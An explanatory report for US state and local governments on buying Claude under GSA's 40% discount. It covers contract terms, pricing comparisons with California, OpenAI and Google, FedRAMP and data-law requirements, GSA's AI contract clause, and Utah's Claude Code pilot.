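The newer number may also be out of date. The July 2026 version of *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) assigned part 538 to the fourth wave of the rewrite of GSA's regulation. GSA's *Part 513* (2026) gives that wave an effective date of 30 November 2026. Clause 552.238-114 was still current in June, but the county should ask the seller for the clause in its present contract.

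The federal terms on disputes, patent indemnity and laws that apply only to federal contracts do not become part of the order. Losing the indemnity could matter to the county because, in the usual federal version, the seller covers the buyer's liability for infringing copyrights and trademarks as well as patents. A county that plans to publish text or code written by Claude should ask for similar protection in its own order.

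The county can add its own terms if they don't conflict with the MAS contract. For example, it might need a term that lets it release its correspondence with the seller when state public records law requires it. The seller doesn't have to accept additional terms, so the county should include them in its request for quotes.

Software companies also have standard terms, which a user may have to accept on screen when opening the product. The county should state in the order that its negotiated terms take precedence, and tell its programmers not to accept new terms on its behalf. If the seller's MAS contract contains GSA's clause on AI, that clause may impose further conditions.

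### Who resolves disputes?

GSA is not a party to the contract between the county and the seller, so if the seller charges the full price for tokens, the county must resolve the problem with the seller. If they can't agree, they can use mediation or go to a state or federal court with jurisdiction over them. Under clause 552.238-114, the court applies federal procurement law and, where relevant, the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that states have adopted.

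When a federal agency has a dispute with a seller, the agency's contracting officer issues a decision, which the seller can appeal to a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims. A county can't use this process, and the federal government isn't liable if the seller fails to perform. The county could still report a serious problem to GSA, which manages the seller's MAS contract.

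### How does GSA collect its fee?

GSA charges sellers an Industrial Funding Fee on their MAS sales, including sales to state and local governments. Under clause 552.238-80, the seller includes the fee in its prices, reports its sales and pays GSA. The rate has long been 0.75%, which would be $450 on a $60,000 order. The county pays nothing directly to GSA and should question a quote that lists the fee separately.

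### Monitoring usage

Once the programmers start using Claude, the county has to track its spending. Wilkinson reported a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that costs are hard to predict under consumption-based pricing, because suppliers aren't transparent about how they calculate and bill token use. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

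This could easily happen in the county's IT department. One programmer might ask Claude a few questions a day while another has it read entire programs for hours. The $60,000 budget averages $250 per programmer per month, but if three of them each spend $2,000 a month, they alone will use $72,000 in a year.

GSA recommends setting usage limits and regularly reviewing consumption reports. The county could set a monthly limit for each programmer and let a manager raise it for a particular project. It should ask the seller whether Claude stops working at the limit or only sends a warning, because a warning won't prevent overspending. It should also compare the first invoice with the quote to check that the seller applied the discount.

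### Other ways to buy Claude

The MAS is one of several ways to buy Claude, but the GSA discount doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

| Route | Is Claude sold there? | Does the 40% discount apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI | Yes | Not at launch, but Anthropic has promised it |
| AWS Marketplace | Claude Enterprise, as of July 2026 | Unclear |
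| A state's own contracts | In California; elsewhere it varies | Not announced |
| NASPO ValuePoint and OMNIA Partners | Unconfirmed | Not announced |

**Buying directly from Anthropic.** Anthropic told public sector customers in July that it could sell to them directly or through Carahsoft. So when it announced in October that the discount applied to direct purchases, it probably meant purchases from Anthropic itself.

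A direct purchase made without a MAS contract falls outside Cooperative Purchasing. A Texas county, for example, couldn't rely on the state law that treats an order from GSA's schedules as meeting competitive bidding requirements. It would have to hold its own competition or qualify for an exemption, and negotiate all its terms with Anthropic. This route makes most sense for a purchase too small to require bids, or for a county that already has a contract with Anthropic. The county should get the discount in writing, since it couldn't cite a GSA contract.

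A government that uses Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI buys it from the cloud provider, Amazon or Google, and usually pays per token. This may be the easiest route for a county that already has a contract with either company, because it can add Claude to its existing account. However, governments that buy this way have to wait for the discount.

AWS Marketplace is Amazon's online store for other companies' software. In July, Anthropic said Claude Enterprise was its only product there. A purchase there could count as either a direct sale or a sale through a cloud provider, and Anthropic hasn't explained which. If it counts as a sale through a cloud provider, the buyer may have to wait for the discount, so the county should ask which applies before it orders.

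Many states have master contracts with software suppliers or resellers that their local governments can also use. California negotiated its own half-price deal for Claude, according to *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (Constantin, 2026). A county in another state could ask its state purchasing office whether any existing contract includes Claude. The GSA discount wouldn't automatically apply to purchases under that contract, since it comes from a different agreement.

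**Cooperative contracts.** NASPO ValuePoint is the cooperative purchasing arm of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One state leads a competition for a contract, and other states can then sign up to use it. OMNIA Partners is a company that offers similar contracts, with a public body running the competition.

Carahsoft has sold software through both organisations, so Claude may be available through them, but a county would need to confirm that with Carahsoft. In its October announcement, Anthropic mentioned the MAS, direct sales and cloud providers, but no state or cooperative contracts.

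A cooperative contract could still help if the county's law accepts competitions run by other states but not GSA's. The county could show the seller GSA's listing and ask it to match the 40% discount. Nothing announced requires the seller to agree, but it may prefer a discounted sale to losing the order.

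## What would Claude cost, and how does the price compare with other government offers?

At 40% off, a state pays $1.20 to $4.80 per million tokens that Claude reads and $6 to $24 per million it writes, depending on the model. It probably also pays about $20 a month for each employee with a Claude Enterprise account. For employees who use Claude a lot, this is likely to cost less than California's half-price deal. OpenAI offers a bigger discount and no user fee, but its product could still cost more for a given job.

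### List prices and the discount

Anthropic charges a higher price for output, the text Claude writes, than for input, the text it reads. The list prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The last column is the discounted cost of summarising a 100-page contract, assuming the contract is about 60,000 tokens long and the summary 2,000.

| Model | List price per million tokens (input / output) | With 40% off | Contract summary with 40% off |
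|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.80 / $24 | 34 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2.40 / $12 | 17 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 / $6 | 8 cents |

The choice of model affects the bill more than the discount does. Fable 5.2 at 40% off costs more per token than Opus 5.5 at full price, and discounted Opus costs more than full-price Sonnet. A department that moves its routine work from Fable to Sonnet pays 75% less per token for that work, although it may lose some of the saving if Sonnet needs more attempts to get the work right.

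Anthropic charges 10% more to run the model only in the United States, and twice the standard price for a "fast mode" that makes Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster. If the government discount also applies to these surcharges, a state would pay 34% less than the standard list price for US-only processing and 20% more than the standard list price for fast mode.

Work that doesn't need an immediate answer may be cheaper. In a rate card for its previous models, Anthropic charged half price for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and gets the answers later. An office could use this to sort a backlog of forms. Anthropic also wrote in the rate card that promotional pricing "is not a list price", so if Anthropic temporarily cuts a model's price for everyone, a state may not get 40% off the lower price.

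### The fee for each user

According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the standard fee for a Claude Enterprise user covers access but not usage, and the company bills every token separately at API rates. Morph, a software vendor that publishes guides to Anthropic's prices, gives the fee as $20 per user per month, billed annually. The fee for Claude for Government may be different.

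Government buyers probably have to pay a user fee under the GSA agreement too. In September, GSA advertised OpenAI's deal as having "no platform-access fee". If Anthropic had waived its own fee in October, it would have had good reason to announce it, but it didn't. The main evidence against this is Constantin's report that agencies "pay only for what they use", which, taken literally, rules out charging $20 a month for an employee who never opens Claude.

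It is also unclear whether small governments can buy only the seats they need. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* sets a minimum of 20 users for customers who buy online and 50 for those who buy through its sales staff. At $20 per user per month, that is $4,800 or $12,000 a year, plus usage charges. The GSA agreement has no minimum spend, which may remove these minimums, but a town with eight employees would need to confirm this before ordering.

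The agreement spares governments from committing to a monthly amount of spending. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* that Anthropic had begun requiring this commitment from business customers, based on its own estimate of their token use. For an agency whose staff adopt Claude slowly, avoiding the commitment could be worth as much as the discount.

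The user fee is small for people who use Claude heavily. The county from the previous section, with 20 programmers and $60,000 to spend, would pay $4,800 a year in user fees. The remaining $55,200 would buy tokens worth $92,000 at list price. Morph, citing Anthropic's figures, says programmers using Claude Code average $150 to $250 a month each. At that rate, the county's tokens would cost $21,600 to $36,000 a year after the discount, well within its budget. The average may not fit a particular team, though, so the county should rely on its trial.

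### How the bill can grow

A state agency that uses $10,000 of tokens a month at list price would pay $6,000 with the discount. If its usage stayed the same, it would save $108,000 over the 27 months of the agreement.

Usage rarely stays the same. If the agency's usage grows by more than two-thirds, to above about $16,700 a month at list price, its discounted bill will exceed the $10,000 it would have paid at the start without a discount. At 5% growth a month, this happens in the twelfth month, and the bill reaches about $21,000 by the last month of the agreement. The agency still saves 40% on every token, but a budget of $6,000 a month no longer covers the bill.

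Usage can grow much faster than 5% a month. Anthropic says usage across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. Many of those agencies had the $1 offer and so had little reason to limit their use. Usage will probably grow more slowly in a county that pays for every token, but a budget based on the first few months is still likely to be too low.

The analysts' warnings about unpredictable bills apply to Anthropic in particular. Tracy Woo of Forrester gave hers in an August blog post, linked by Wilkinson, about a change in Anthropic's pricing that had shifted the risk of high usage back to customers. In a June press release that Wilkinson also links to, Gartner predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The average of $250 a month or less is far lower, but it is for programmers who mostly supervise Claude. If they leave it working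 on its own for hours, or run several copies at once, their usage no longer depends on how many hours they work.

Another difficulty for governments is that they usually set budgets a year or more ahead. A business whose programmers get good results from Claude can move money to pay for more of it within weeks, but a county department may need a vote of the county board to do the same.

### What spending limits can do

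Claude Enterprise administrators can follow GSA's advice on limiting usage by setting one limit for the whole organisation and another for each person. The lower limit applies.

These limits stop usage rather than just triggering a warning. An organisation that bought Claude online pays for usage in advance through a shared pool of credits. When the credits run out, Claude stops for the whole organisation until someone buys more, so one programmer's heavy use can cut off everyone else. An organisation that bought Claude through Anthropic's sales staff gets a monthly bill for its usage. Anyone who reaches a limit has to wait for the next billing period or ask an administrator to raise it.

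Prepaid credits are the safer choice for an office with a fixed budget, if its rules allow advance payment. A monthly bill is better where an interruption would do harm, such as in a team that responds to cyberattacks, but the limit needs to be well above normal use. A reseller may bill differently from Anthropic, so the buyer should ask which arrangement it will get.

Spending limits don't apply to the user fee. Customers who buy online can't remove users partway through the year, so an agency that signs up 500 employees and finds that only 100 use Claude still pays for the other 400 until its renewal date. At $20 per user per month, those 400 would cost $96,000 over a full year. Starting with a small group would be cheaper, since the agency can add users at any time.

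### California's half-price deal

California announced its own agreement with Anthropic on 29 June 2026, four months before the GSA discount. The Governor's Office offered state agencies, cities and counties "a 50% discounted price per seat" (per user), with free training and technical help.

Fifty percent sounds better than 40%, but the two discounts seem to apply to different parts of the bill. Let S be the monthly fee for one user and U the value of the tokens that this person uses in a month, both at list price. If each deal discounts only its own part, then:

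- under California's deal, the user costs 0.5S + U;
- under GSA's, the user costs S + 0.6U.

GSA's deal is cheaper when U is more than 1.25 times S. With a fee of $20, the two deals cost the same for someone who uses $25 of tokens a month. The table shows one user's monthly cost at different levels of use. The last column shows the cost if GSA buyers don't have to pay the fee.

| Tokens used, at list price | California | GSA, with a $20 user fee | GSA, with no user fee |
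|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $26 | $6 |
| $25 | $35 | $35 | $15 |
| $100 | $110 | $80 | $60 |
| $200 | $210 | $140 | $120 |

California's deal is therefore better for a clerk who uses Claude to edit a few letters a week, and GSA's is better for almost any programmer. If GSA buyers pay no user fee, GSA's deal is cheaper for everyone.

If California's fee included usage, heavy users would be better off with its deal. Anthropic used to sell Enterprise accounts with a flat fee and an allowance of tokens. They cost more than $20, and Anthropic's plan for smaller teams gives some idea of the price. Morph lists an account on that plan with a large allowance at $100 to $125 a month. At half price, a $100 account would cost $50, which would be less than GSA's price with a user fee for anyone who uses more than $50 of tokens a month and stays within the allowance.

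A third possibility is that California gets half off everything. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) describes the offer as "Claude at a 50% discount", and StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* mentions a "50% discounted rate" without specifying what it applies to. If tokens were half price too, California's deal would always cost less than GSA's deal with a user fee.

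The first reading, in which California's discount applies only to the user fee, has the best support. The Governor's Office used the words "per seat". By then, Anthropic had already switched its business customers to a fee that covered only access, and it no longer sells flat-fee Enterprise accounts to new customers. But on this reading California saves only about $10 per user per month, while a typical programmer might use $200 in tokens at full price. That is modest for a statewide negotiation, so California may have obtained usage terms that it hasn't announced. A California department can check the state's purchasing portal, where the Governor's Office promised "transparent pricing".

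A California city may be able to use both deals, buying half-price accounts for its office staff through the state and accounts for its programmers through GSA. If it builds its own software on the Claude API, GSA's discount is clearly the better choice, because California's deal reduces user fees and the API has none. The city would save the most by getting half-price accounts and 40% off tokens on the same order, but neither California nor GSA has said that buyers can combine the two discounts.

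California's deal also includes free training, so an agency that would otherwise pay $20,000 for a course could spend less overall under that deal even if its tokens cost somewhat more.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's agreement with GSA is the closest competitor to the Claude deal, because state, local and tribal governments can use it too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company waives its user fee, halves the price of usage and requires no minimum commitment. The offer ends on 31 December 2028, a month before the Claude discount does.

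ChatGPT's lack of a per-user fee matters most to a government that wants to give AI to all its staff. If Claude costs $20 per user per month, an agency with 1,000 employees would pay $240,000 a year even if nobody used it, while ChatGPT would cost nothing until employees used it. OpenAI also promises usage estimates, spending controls and advice on managing costs to help agencies budget. Government security teams also get half off Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's service for cyber defenders.

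The discounts on usage are harder to compare. As Bot Mutiny pointed out, OpenAI and GSA announced no price per token for ChatGPT. List prices would not be enough for a comparison either, because each company divides text into tokens differently, so the same document can be a different number of tokens for each model. Some models also write far more than others while working towards an answer, and the customer generally pays for that text too.

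Suppose both companies charge an average of $5 per million tokens at list price, and a job takes ChatGPT 2 million tokens and Claude 1.5 million. After the discounts, ChatGPT costs $5 and Claude costs $4.50, even though Claude's discount is smaller. If Claude also needed 2 million tokens, it would cost $6. Leaving aside user fees, Claude is cheaper only if its list-price cost for the job is at least 17% lower than ChatGPT's.

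The quality of the work can matter more than all of this. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends six extra minutes correcting one model's answer, that adds $5, as much as the entire job cost in the example. A government choosing between the two should give both models the same few dozen real tasks, then add up each model's token charges, user fees and staff time spent on corrections.

### Google's offer

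Google's main AI offer through GSA, Gemini for Government, is far cheaper, but states can't use it. A federal agency pays 47 cents in total, and in August GSA also listed 20% off Google's own cloud services as part of the deal. On 25 November GSA still listed the Gemini price and its very cheap offers from xAI and Perplexity as open only to federal agencies. The xAI and Perplexity offers run until March 2027.

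GSA has repeatedly postponed the end of Google's offer. The date was 30 September in August's listing, 15 November when Wilkinson wrote about it in October, and February 2027 by late November. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their discounts to states when they gave up their $1 prices and began charging by usage. Google may do the same when its 47-cent price ends, though it hasn't said it will. A state that is in no hurry could keep its first order for Claude or ChatGPT short, so that it can consider Google's terms next spring.

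### Will the agreement save $1 billion?

Anthropic wrote that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion". The basis for the figure is not public, and Anthropic didn't say who made the estimate, what period it covers, or whether "the government" includes states and cities.

If the estimated $1 billion saving comes entirely from the 40% discount on tokens, governments would have to use $2.5 billion of Claude at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it. Over 27 months, that is about $93 million of usage a month at list price. The county with 20 programmers, spending its full $60,000 a year on discounted tokens, would use $225,000 of Claude at list price over the whole term. It would take about 11,000 such counties to reach $2.5 billion, and the United States has a little over 3,000 counties.

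Most of the usage would therefore have to come from large organisations, presumably mostly federal ones. The 500 or so government organisations that Anthropic counts as users would need to average roughly $185,000 of usage a month each at list price. That is very heavy use, though not absurd for a large federal department, particularly if usage keeps growing quickly.

Whether the discount counts as a saving depends on the comparison. Compared with list prices, a government that buys $2.5 billion of tokens for $1.5 billion saves $1 billion. But some governments would buy much less at full price, or choose a competitor, and for them that figure overstates the benefit. Federal agencies that had Claude for $1 will pay more, although they should get better models. The saving is clearest for a state that was already paying list price, since it gets 40% off something it was going to buy anyway.

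A saving of $1 billion would also be large compared with the more than $1.8 billion that GSA claims OneGov as a whole has saved since it began, as reported by Constantin. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's agreement requires it to give GSA data on usage and savings. If Anthropic has accepted the same condition, GSA will be able to check the $1 billion estimate against what governments buy.

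## Which security, data and contract rules apply to these buyers?

State and local governments can get a version of Claude that meets FedRAMP's High standard, but GSA's purchasing page lists a different version, Claude Enterprise, which has no FedRAMP authorisation yet. FedRAMP is mandatory for federal agencies. States and cities have to follow their own security rules and any that come with particular kinds of data, so how much the missing authorisation matters depends on the records they want to put into Claude.

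### What FedRAMP assesses

FedRAMP assesses how well a cloud service protects government data. An assessor checks, for example, who can reach the data and how the provider encrypts it and would detect a break-in. The provider then has to keep reporting on its security. FedRAMP doesn't test whether Claude's answers are correct.

The Moderate level is for systems where a security failure could cause serious harm, such as a large financial loss. The High level is for systems where the harm could be severe or catastrophic, including loss of life. FedRAMP's traditional process has 323 security requirements at Moderate and 410 at High.

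FedRAMP has begun to replace these names with classes. Class C is closest to Moderate and Class D to High (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). FedRAMP is also introducing 20x, a faster process that relies more on measurements of a product's security than on written descriptions of it.

### Which versions of Claude have authorisation?

FedRAMP authorises cloud services, not AI models, so the same Claude model can be covered by an authorisation in one product but not in another. The table shows the FedRAMP status of each route on 25 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, and whether the GSA discount was available through that route at launch.

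| Route | FedRAMP status | 40% discount at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | High | Yes |
| Claude Enterprise | None; Moderate in process | Yes |
| Claude API, bought from Anthropic | None | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | High | No |
| Amazon Bedrock in the US East and West regions | Moderate | No |
| Google Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | High | No |

A state that wants to build its own software on Claude therefore has to choose, for now, between the discount and a FedRAMP environment.

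The state also has to set up its cloud account correctly. On Amazon, only GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for government work, provides High. On Google, the state needs Assured Workloads, a setting that applies extra controls. Amazon gets each model authorised separately, so a new model may not be covered on the day Anthropic releases it.

Verified public sector security teams can now use some of the newest models (Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) in GovCloud for cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The term "public sector" suggests that state teams can apply too.

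Claude Enterprise may not be authorised for some time. In September, FedRAMP listed an Anthropic product in the 20x process as "Not yet certified", and Will reported on 3 November that the company was still in the process. Anthropic has no confirmed timeline. OpenAI's ChatGPT already has a Class C certification from the pilot phase of 20x.

GSA says cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it, which explains how GSA can list Claude Enterprise. Anthropic says the product is suitable for government work that doesn't require FedRAMP. A parks department could reasonably use it to draft newsletters.

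### Can states and cities get Claude for Government?

Anthropic offers Claude to federal, state and local agencies, and to organisations that support government work, such as contractors. It also accepts "qualifying public sector organizations" but doesn't mention tribes or territories, so those governments should ask whether they qualify. Buyers start by sending a form to Anthropic's sales team.

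The product runs in a desktop app connected to a secure environment operated by Palantir, a software company with many government customers. Staff can't use it in a web browser or on a phone. FedRAMP lists the product under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services", so a city's security officer who searches for Anthropic may not find it.

Claude for Government, the more secure product, may also be cheaper than Claude Enterprise for a very small town, or for a large agency where most people use Claude only occasionally. Claude Enterprise has a user fee and a minimum number of users. Claude for Government had a user fee in July, but Anthropic now sells it as prepaid usage, with no user fee, no minimum number of users and a hard cap on spending. Anthropic sells this usage in fixed increments, so a buyer may want to ask how much it has to pay for at a time.

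### GovRAMP and the state's own duties

FedRAMP authorisation covers the provider's side of security. The state or local government still decides who gets an account, which files Claude can open and what staff may paste into it. If a county gives every employee access to a shared folder of child protection cases, FedRAMP High won't prevent an employee who shouldn't see them from asking Claude about them.

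States can also require their own certification. Texas, for example, has a programme called TX-RAMP for cloud services used by its state agencies. It accepts FedRAMP authorisation as evidence, but an agency still has to check that the particular product is on the state's list.

GovRAMP is the closest equivalent to FedRAMP for state and local governments. It is a non-profit, known as StateRAMP until 2025, that reviews cloud products against security standards similar to FedRAMP's and publishes a list of those that pass. Each government decides whether to require a GovRAMP listing. A provider with FedRAMP authorisation can reuse much of its paperwork, but it still has to apply to GovRAMP.

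Anthropic's government page doesn't list a GovRAMP status for any Claude product. A state that requires one should search GovRAMP's list for both Anthropic and Palantir. If neither is listed, it should ask the seller. For Claude on Bedrock, it should look up Amazon, and for Claude on Vertex AI, it should look up Google.

### Criminal justice, tax, health and student records

The FBI's CJIS Security Policy protects information from the bureau's criminal justice databases, such as fingerprints and criminal histories. It sets rules for encryption, access logs and background checks on people who can see unencrypted data, including a supplier's staff. The policy would apply to a police department that wanted Claude to summarise suspects' criminal histories for detectives.

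Anthropic says agencies with this kind of data typically use Claude for Government, Bedrock in GovCloud or Vertex AI with Assured Workloads, in an environment their own security team has approved. Anthropic is advising agencies on which product to choose, not stating that the product meets the FBI's policy. The police department should ask the state office that oversees access to FBI data before putting any of it into Claude.

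**Tax records.** The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shares federal tax information with state agencies under the conditions in its Publication 1075. A state revenue department would have to meet these conditions to have Claude compare state and federal returns for unreported income. The IRS has required agencies to give it advance notice and to keep this information only in cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation, which rules out Claude Enterprise for now. Anthropic suggests the same products as for criminal justice data.

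HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to bodies such as county clinics and state Medicaid agencies. It does not require FedRAMP High, and FedRAMP High is not enough to comply with it. Before a clinic lets Claude summarise patients' notes, it needs a business associate agreement, a contract in which the supplier accepts legal duties to protect the data.

Anthropic will sign these agreements with Claude Enterprise and API customers and offers them a "HIPAA-ready" configuration, which it recommends for state and local bodies with health data. A clinic that prefers Claude for Government should ask whether Anthropic will sign one for that product too. A clinic that uses Bedrock or Vertex AI needs an agreement with the cloud provider.

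**Student records.** FERPA, the federal law on education records, lets a school share records with a supplier that does work the school would otherwise do itself. The school must keep direct control over how the supplier uses the records. A teacher who asked Claude to draft a support plan for a disabled pupil would be sharing such records.

Anthropic's government page covers criminal justice, tax and health data but not student records. A school district would need to write FERPA's limits into its order. The district should also check state law, which can be stricter. New York requires particular privacy terms in contracts with companies that receive student data.

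### Are prompts and answers public records?

Officials' questions to Claude and its answers will often be public records, because state public records laws generally cover anything a public body creates or receives in its work, whatever the format. If a city planner asks Claude to summarise residents' objections to a new housing estate, a resident may be able to request both the question and the answer. The question could reveal more than the answer, for example if the planner told Claude to play down complaints about traffic.

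Exemptions vary by state and may protect drafts, legal advice or personal information. A city also has to keep its records for set periods, usually based on their content. It may be able to delete a request to correct a letter's grammar almost immediately, but it may have to keep an analysis used in a planning decision for years.

Claude for Government makes it harder for a city to keep required records. The desktop app keeps conversation history on the agency's own device, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, and the usage data that administrators can export doesn't include what people wrote. This is good for privacy, but if an employee leaves and the IT department wipes the laptop, the city could lose records it had to keep. The city should back up the conversations or tell staff to save the important ones elsewhere.

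Claude Enterprise gives administrators more central control. They can set how long to keep data, and the Compliance API lets an organisation's own software retrieve information about how people use Claude. A city could connect its records system to the API after checking that the API captures full conversations.

Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training models on business customers' content. It normally deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but could keep material flagged for breaking its usage rules for up to two years. Those terms may have changed, and they may not apply to Claude for Government or to Claude bought from Amazon or Google. A government should write a ban on training and a deletion period into its order.

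### GSA's contract clause on AI

GSA has written a clause that covers some of the same data questions for contracts involving large language models (LLMs) such as Claude. After drafts in March and June 2026, GSA issued the clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its contract rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it would take effect on 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment.

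According to Will and to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a law firm, the clause has these main effects:

- The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.
- It has seven days to report a change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate.
- The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time.
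- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts on screen.
- Companies that provide hosting or support may see government data only as far as their work requires.

The June draft also gave the government ownership of its inputs and outputs and barred contractors from training models on them (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA probably kept these protections, since the clause is mainly meant to safeguard government data, but buyers would need to check the final text to be sure.

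GSA was also concerned about information on how the government uses AI. If a tax agency suddenly sends thousands of questions about one industry, the pattern could reveal an investigation even if nobody reads the questions. The final clause defines records of this kind.

#### The "unbiased AI principles"

The most disputed part of the drafts came from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the March draft, the government could end a contract if the contractor failed to meet these principles, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

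GSA removed most of this language. The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity in answers to factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported that contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant.

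#### Industry's objections and GSA's reasons

Companies objected that GSA was holding them responsible for things they couldn't control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quoted the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, as saying that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The objection is fair in Claude's case, because a reseller such as Carahsoft holds the MAS contract but Anthropic trains the model.

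Palantir made a similar argument about platforms that run other companies' models and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, warned that the June draft would shut out freely available models, because their publishers may have no contract with the government and may never see its data. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed some of the June changes but asked for more time to comply (PSC 2026).

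GSA argues that the clause is needed to protect government data consistently when an LLM processes it. The agency also has to follow the executive order. A spokesperson told Will that the revisions would cut duplicated compliance work and make the clause more workable for commercial suppliers.

The final version meets some of the objections. A contractor must use "best efforts" when vetting its AI subcontractors, which is more realistic for a reseller than guaranteeing how Claude behaves. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failures, GSA also caps the decommissioning costs the contractor can owe at 25% of the order's value.

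#### Does the clause reach state and local orders?

The clause can probably apply to state and local orders once it is in the seller's Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) contract, because most MAS terms pass into those orders and GSA doesn't appear to have exempted this one. GSA planned to add the clause to the MAS on 6 November, according to Wiley, but a county should ask whether the seller's contract now includes it.

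GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "Government" to include bodies authorised to use GSA's contracts under section 502 of title 40, the law behind Cooperative Purchasing. If the final clause keeps that definition, it protects a county's data as well as a federal agency's. If GSA narrowed the definition to federal agencies, a county could have the clause in its order and still get little protection from it.

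The clause would help most counties, since it puts nearly all the duties on the seller. But the seller sends its warnings to the contracting officer, who may be a GSA official, so the county should ask for copies. It should also put the data protections it needs in its own order. This matters even more for purchases outside the MAS. Anthropic now says that Carahsoft also sells Claude through NASPO ValuePoint and OMNIA Partners, and GSA's clause wouldn't automatically apply to those contracts.

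## Who is using Claude in state and local government, and what results are reported?

State and local governments use Claude mainly to write and update software, find security weaknesses and help with benefits paperwork. Utah, California and Maryland have published the most about their use. The reported results are encouraging, but most are users' own estimates or brief claims by Anthropic. As of early December 2026, no state or local government appears to have announced an order under the October agreement.

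### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local government organisations as users, but doesn't say how many are state or local, or how it defines an organisation. A state with 30 agencies using Claude might count once or 30 times, and an office with three accounts might count as much as a whole department. Even if all 500 were local governments, they would be less than 1% of the roughly 90,000 in the United States.

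Anthropic also says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February 2026. It gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 500 people to 4,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. The figure also excludes people who use Claude Enterprise or a program built on the Claude API.

Federal staff may account for most of the growth, since their agencies could get Claude for Government for $1 during those months. In July, Anthropic also added test versions of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a tool that works with the files on a person's computer. These additions probably attracted programmers and office staff who had little use for the earlier version.

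The new discount can't have affected either figure, because Anthropic published both on the day it announced the agreement. They are still a useful baseline for later comparison. If Anthropic publishes the same figures in a year and separates state and local users from federal ones, it will be easier to judge whether the lower price made a difference.

### Utah's pilot

Utah's Division of Technology Services gave Claude Code to 34 software developers for four weeks in early 2026. The fullest account is *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, an interview Anthropic sponsored on the news site Axios with Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, and Christian Napier, the state's director of AI.

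The developers worked in 10 agencies according to the interview, but GovTech's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah*, which covers a talk Napier gave in April, reports 11. The state surveyed the developers soon after the start and again at the end. The table converts the survey percentages into numbers of developers, assuming all 34 answered.

| What developers reported | Share | Approximate number of people |
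|---|---|---|
| A working environment within 30 minutes | 80% | 27 |
| A "magic moment", or early success, within an hour | 77% | 26 |
| At least 20 hours saved over the four weeks | 71% | 24 |
| More than 40 hours saved | 29% | 10 |

Some developers may have skipped the first survey, since no whole number of people out of 34 is exactly 80%. The group was also small enough that one changed answer would move each figure by about three percentage points.

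The set-up time is probably the most reliable result, because developers could see when the tool was working. But to estimate the hours they saved, they had to guess how long the same work would have taken without Claude. Neither official mentions a comparison group without Claude, or any count of completed tasks or bugs. The officials also don't explain how Utah chose the 34, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

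Napier described the savings as "a 25% time-reclaimed metric". A developer working 40 hours a week would have to save 40 hours in four weeks to reach 25%, and only about 10 said they had saved more than that. If those 10 saved 40 hours each, another 14 saved 20 hours each and the rest saved nothing, the total is 680 hours, or 12.5% of the group's working time. The real average may have been higher, but the published figures don't support an average of 25% for the whole group.

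Even 12.5% would be worth a lot compared with the tool's price. Utah's officials gave no cost for the pilot, but at Morph's average of $150 to $250 per programmer per month, 34 developers would use $5,100 to $8,500 of tokens at list price. If an hour of a developer's time costs the state $50, 680 hours are worth $34,000. Even if the developers overestimated their savings fourfold, the time saved would still roughly cover the cost of the tokens. The survey is weak evidence of how much time Claude saves, but it's enough to justify a larger trial.

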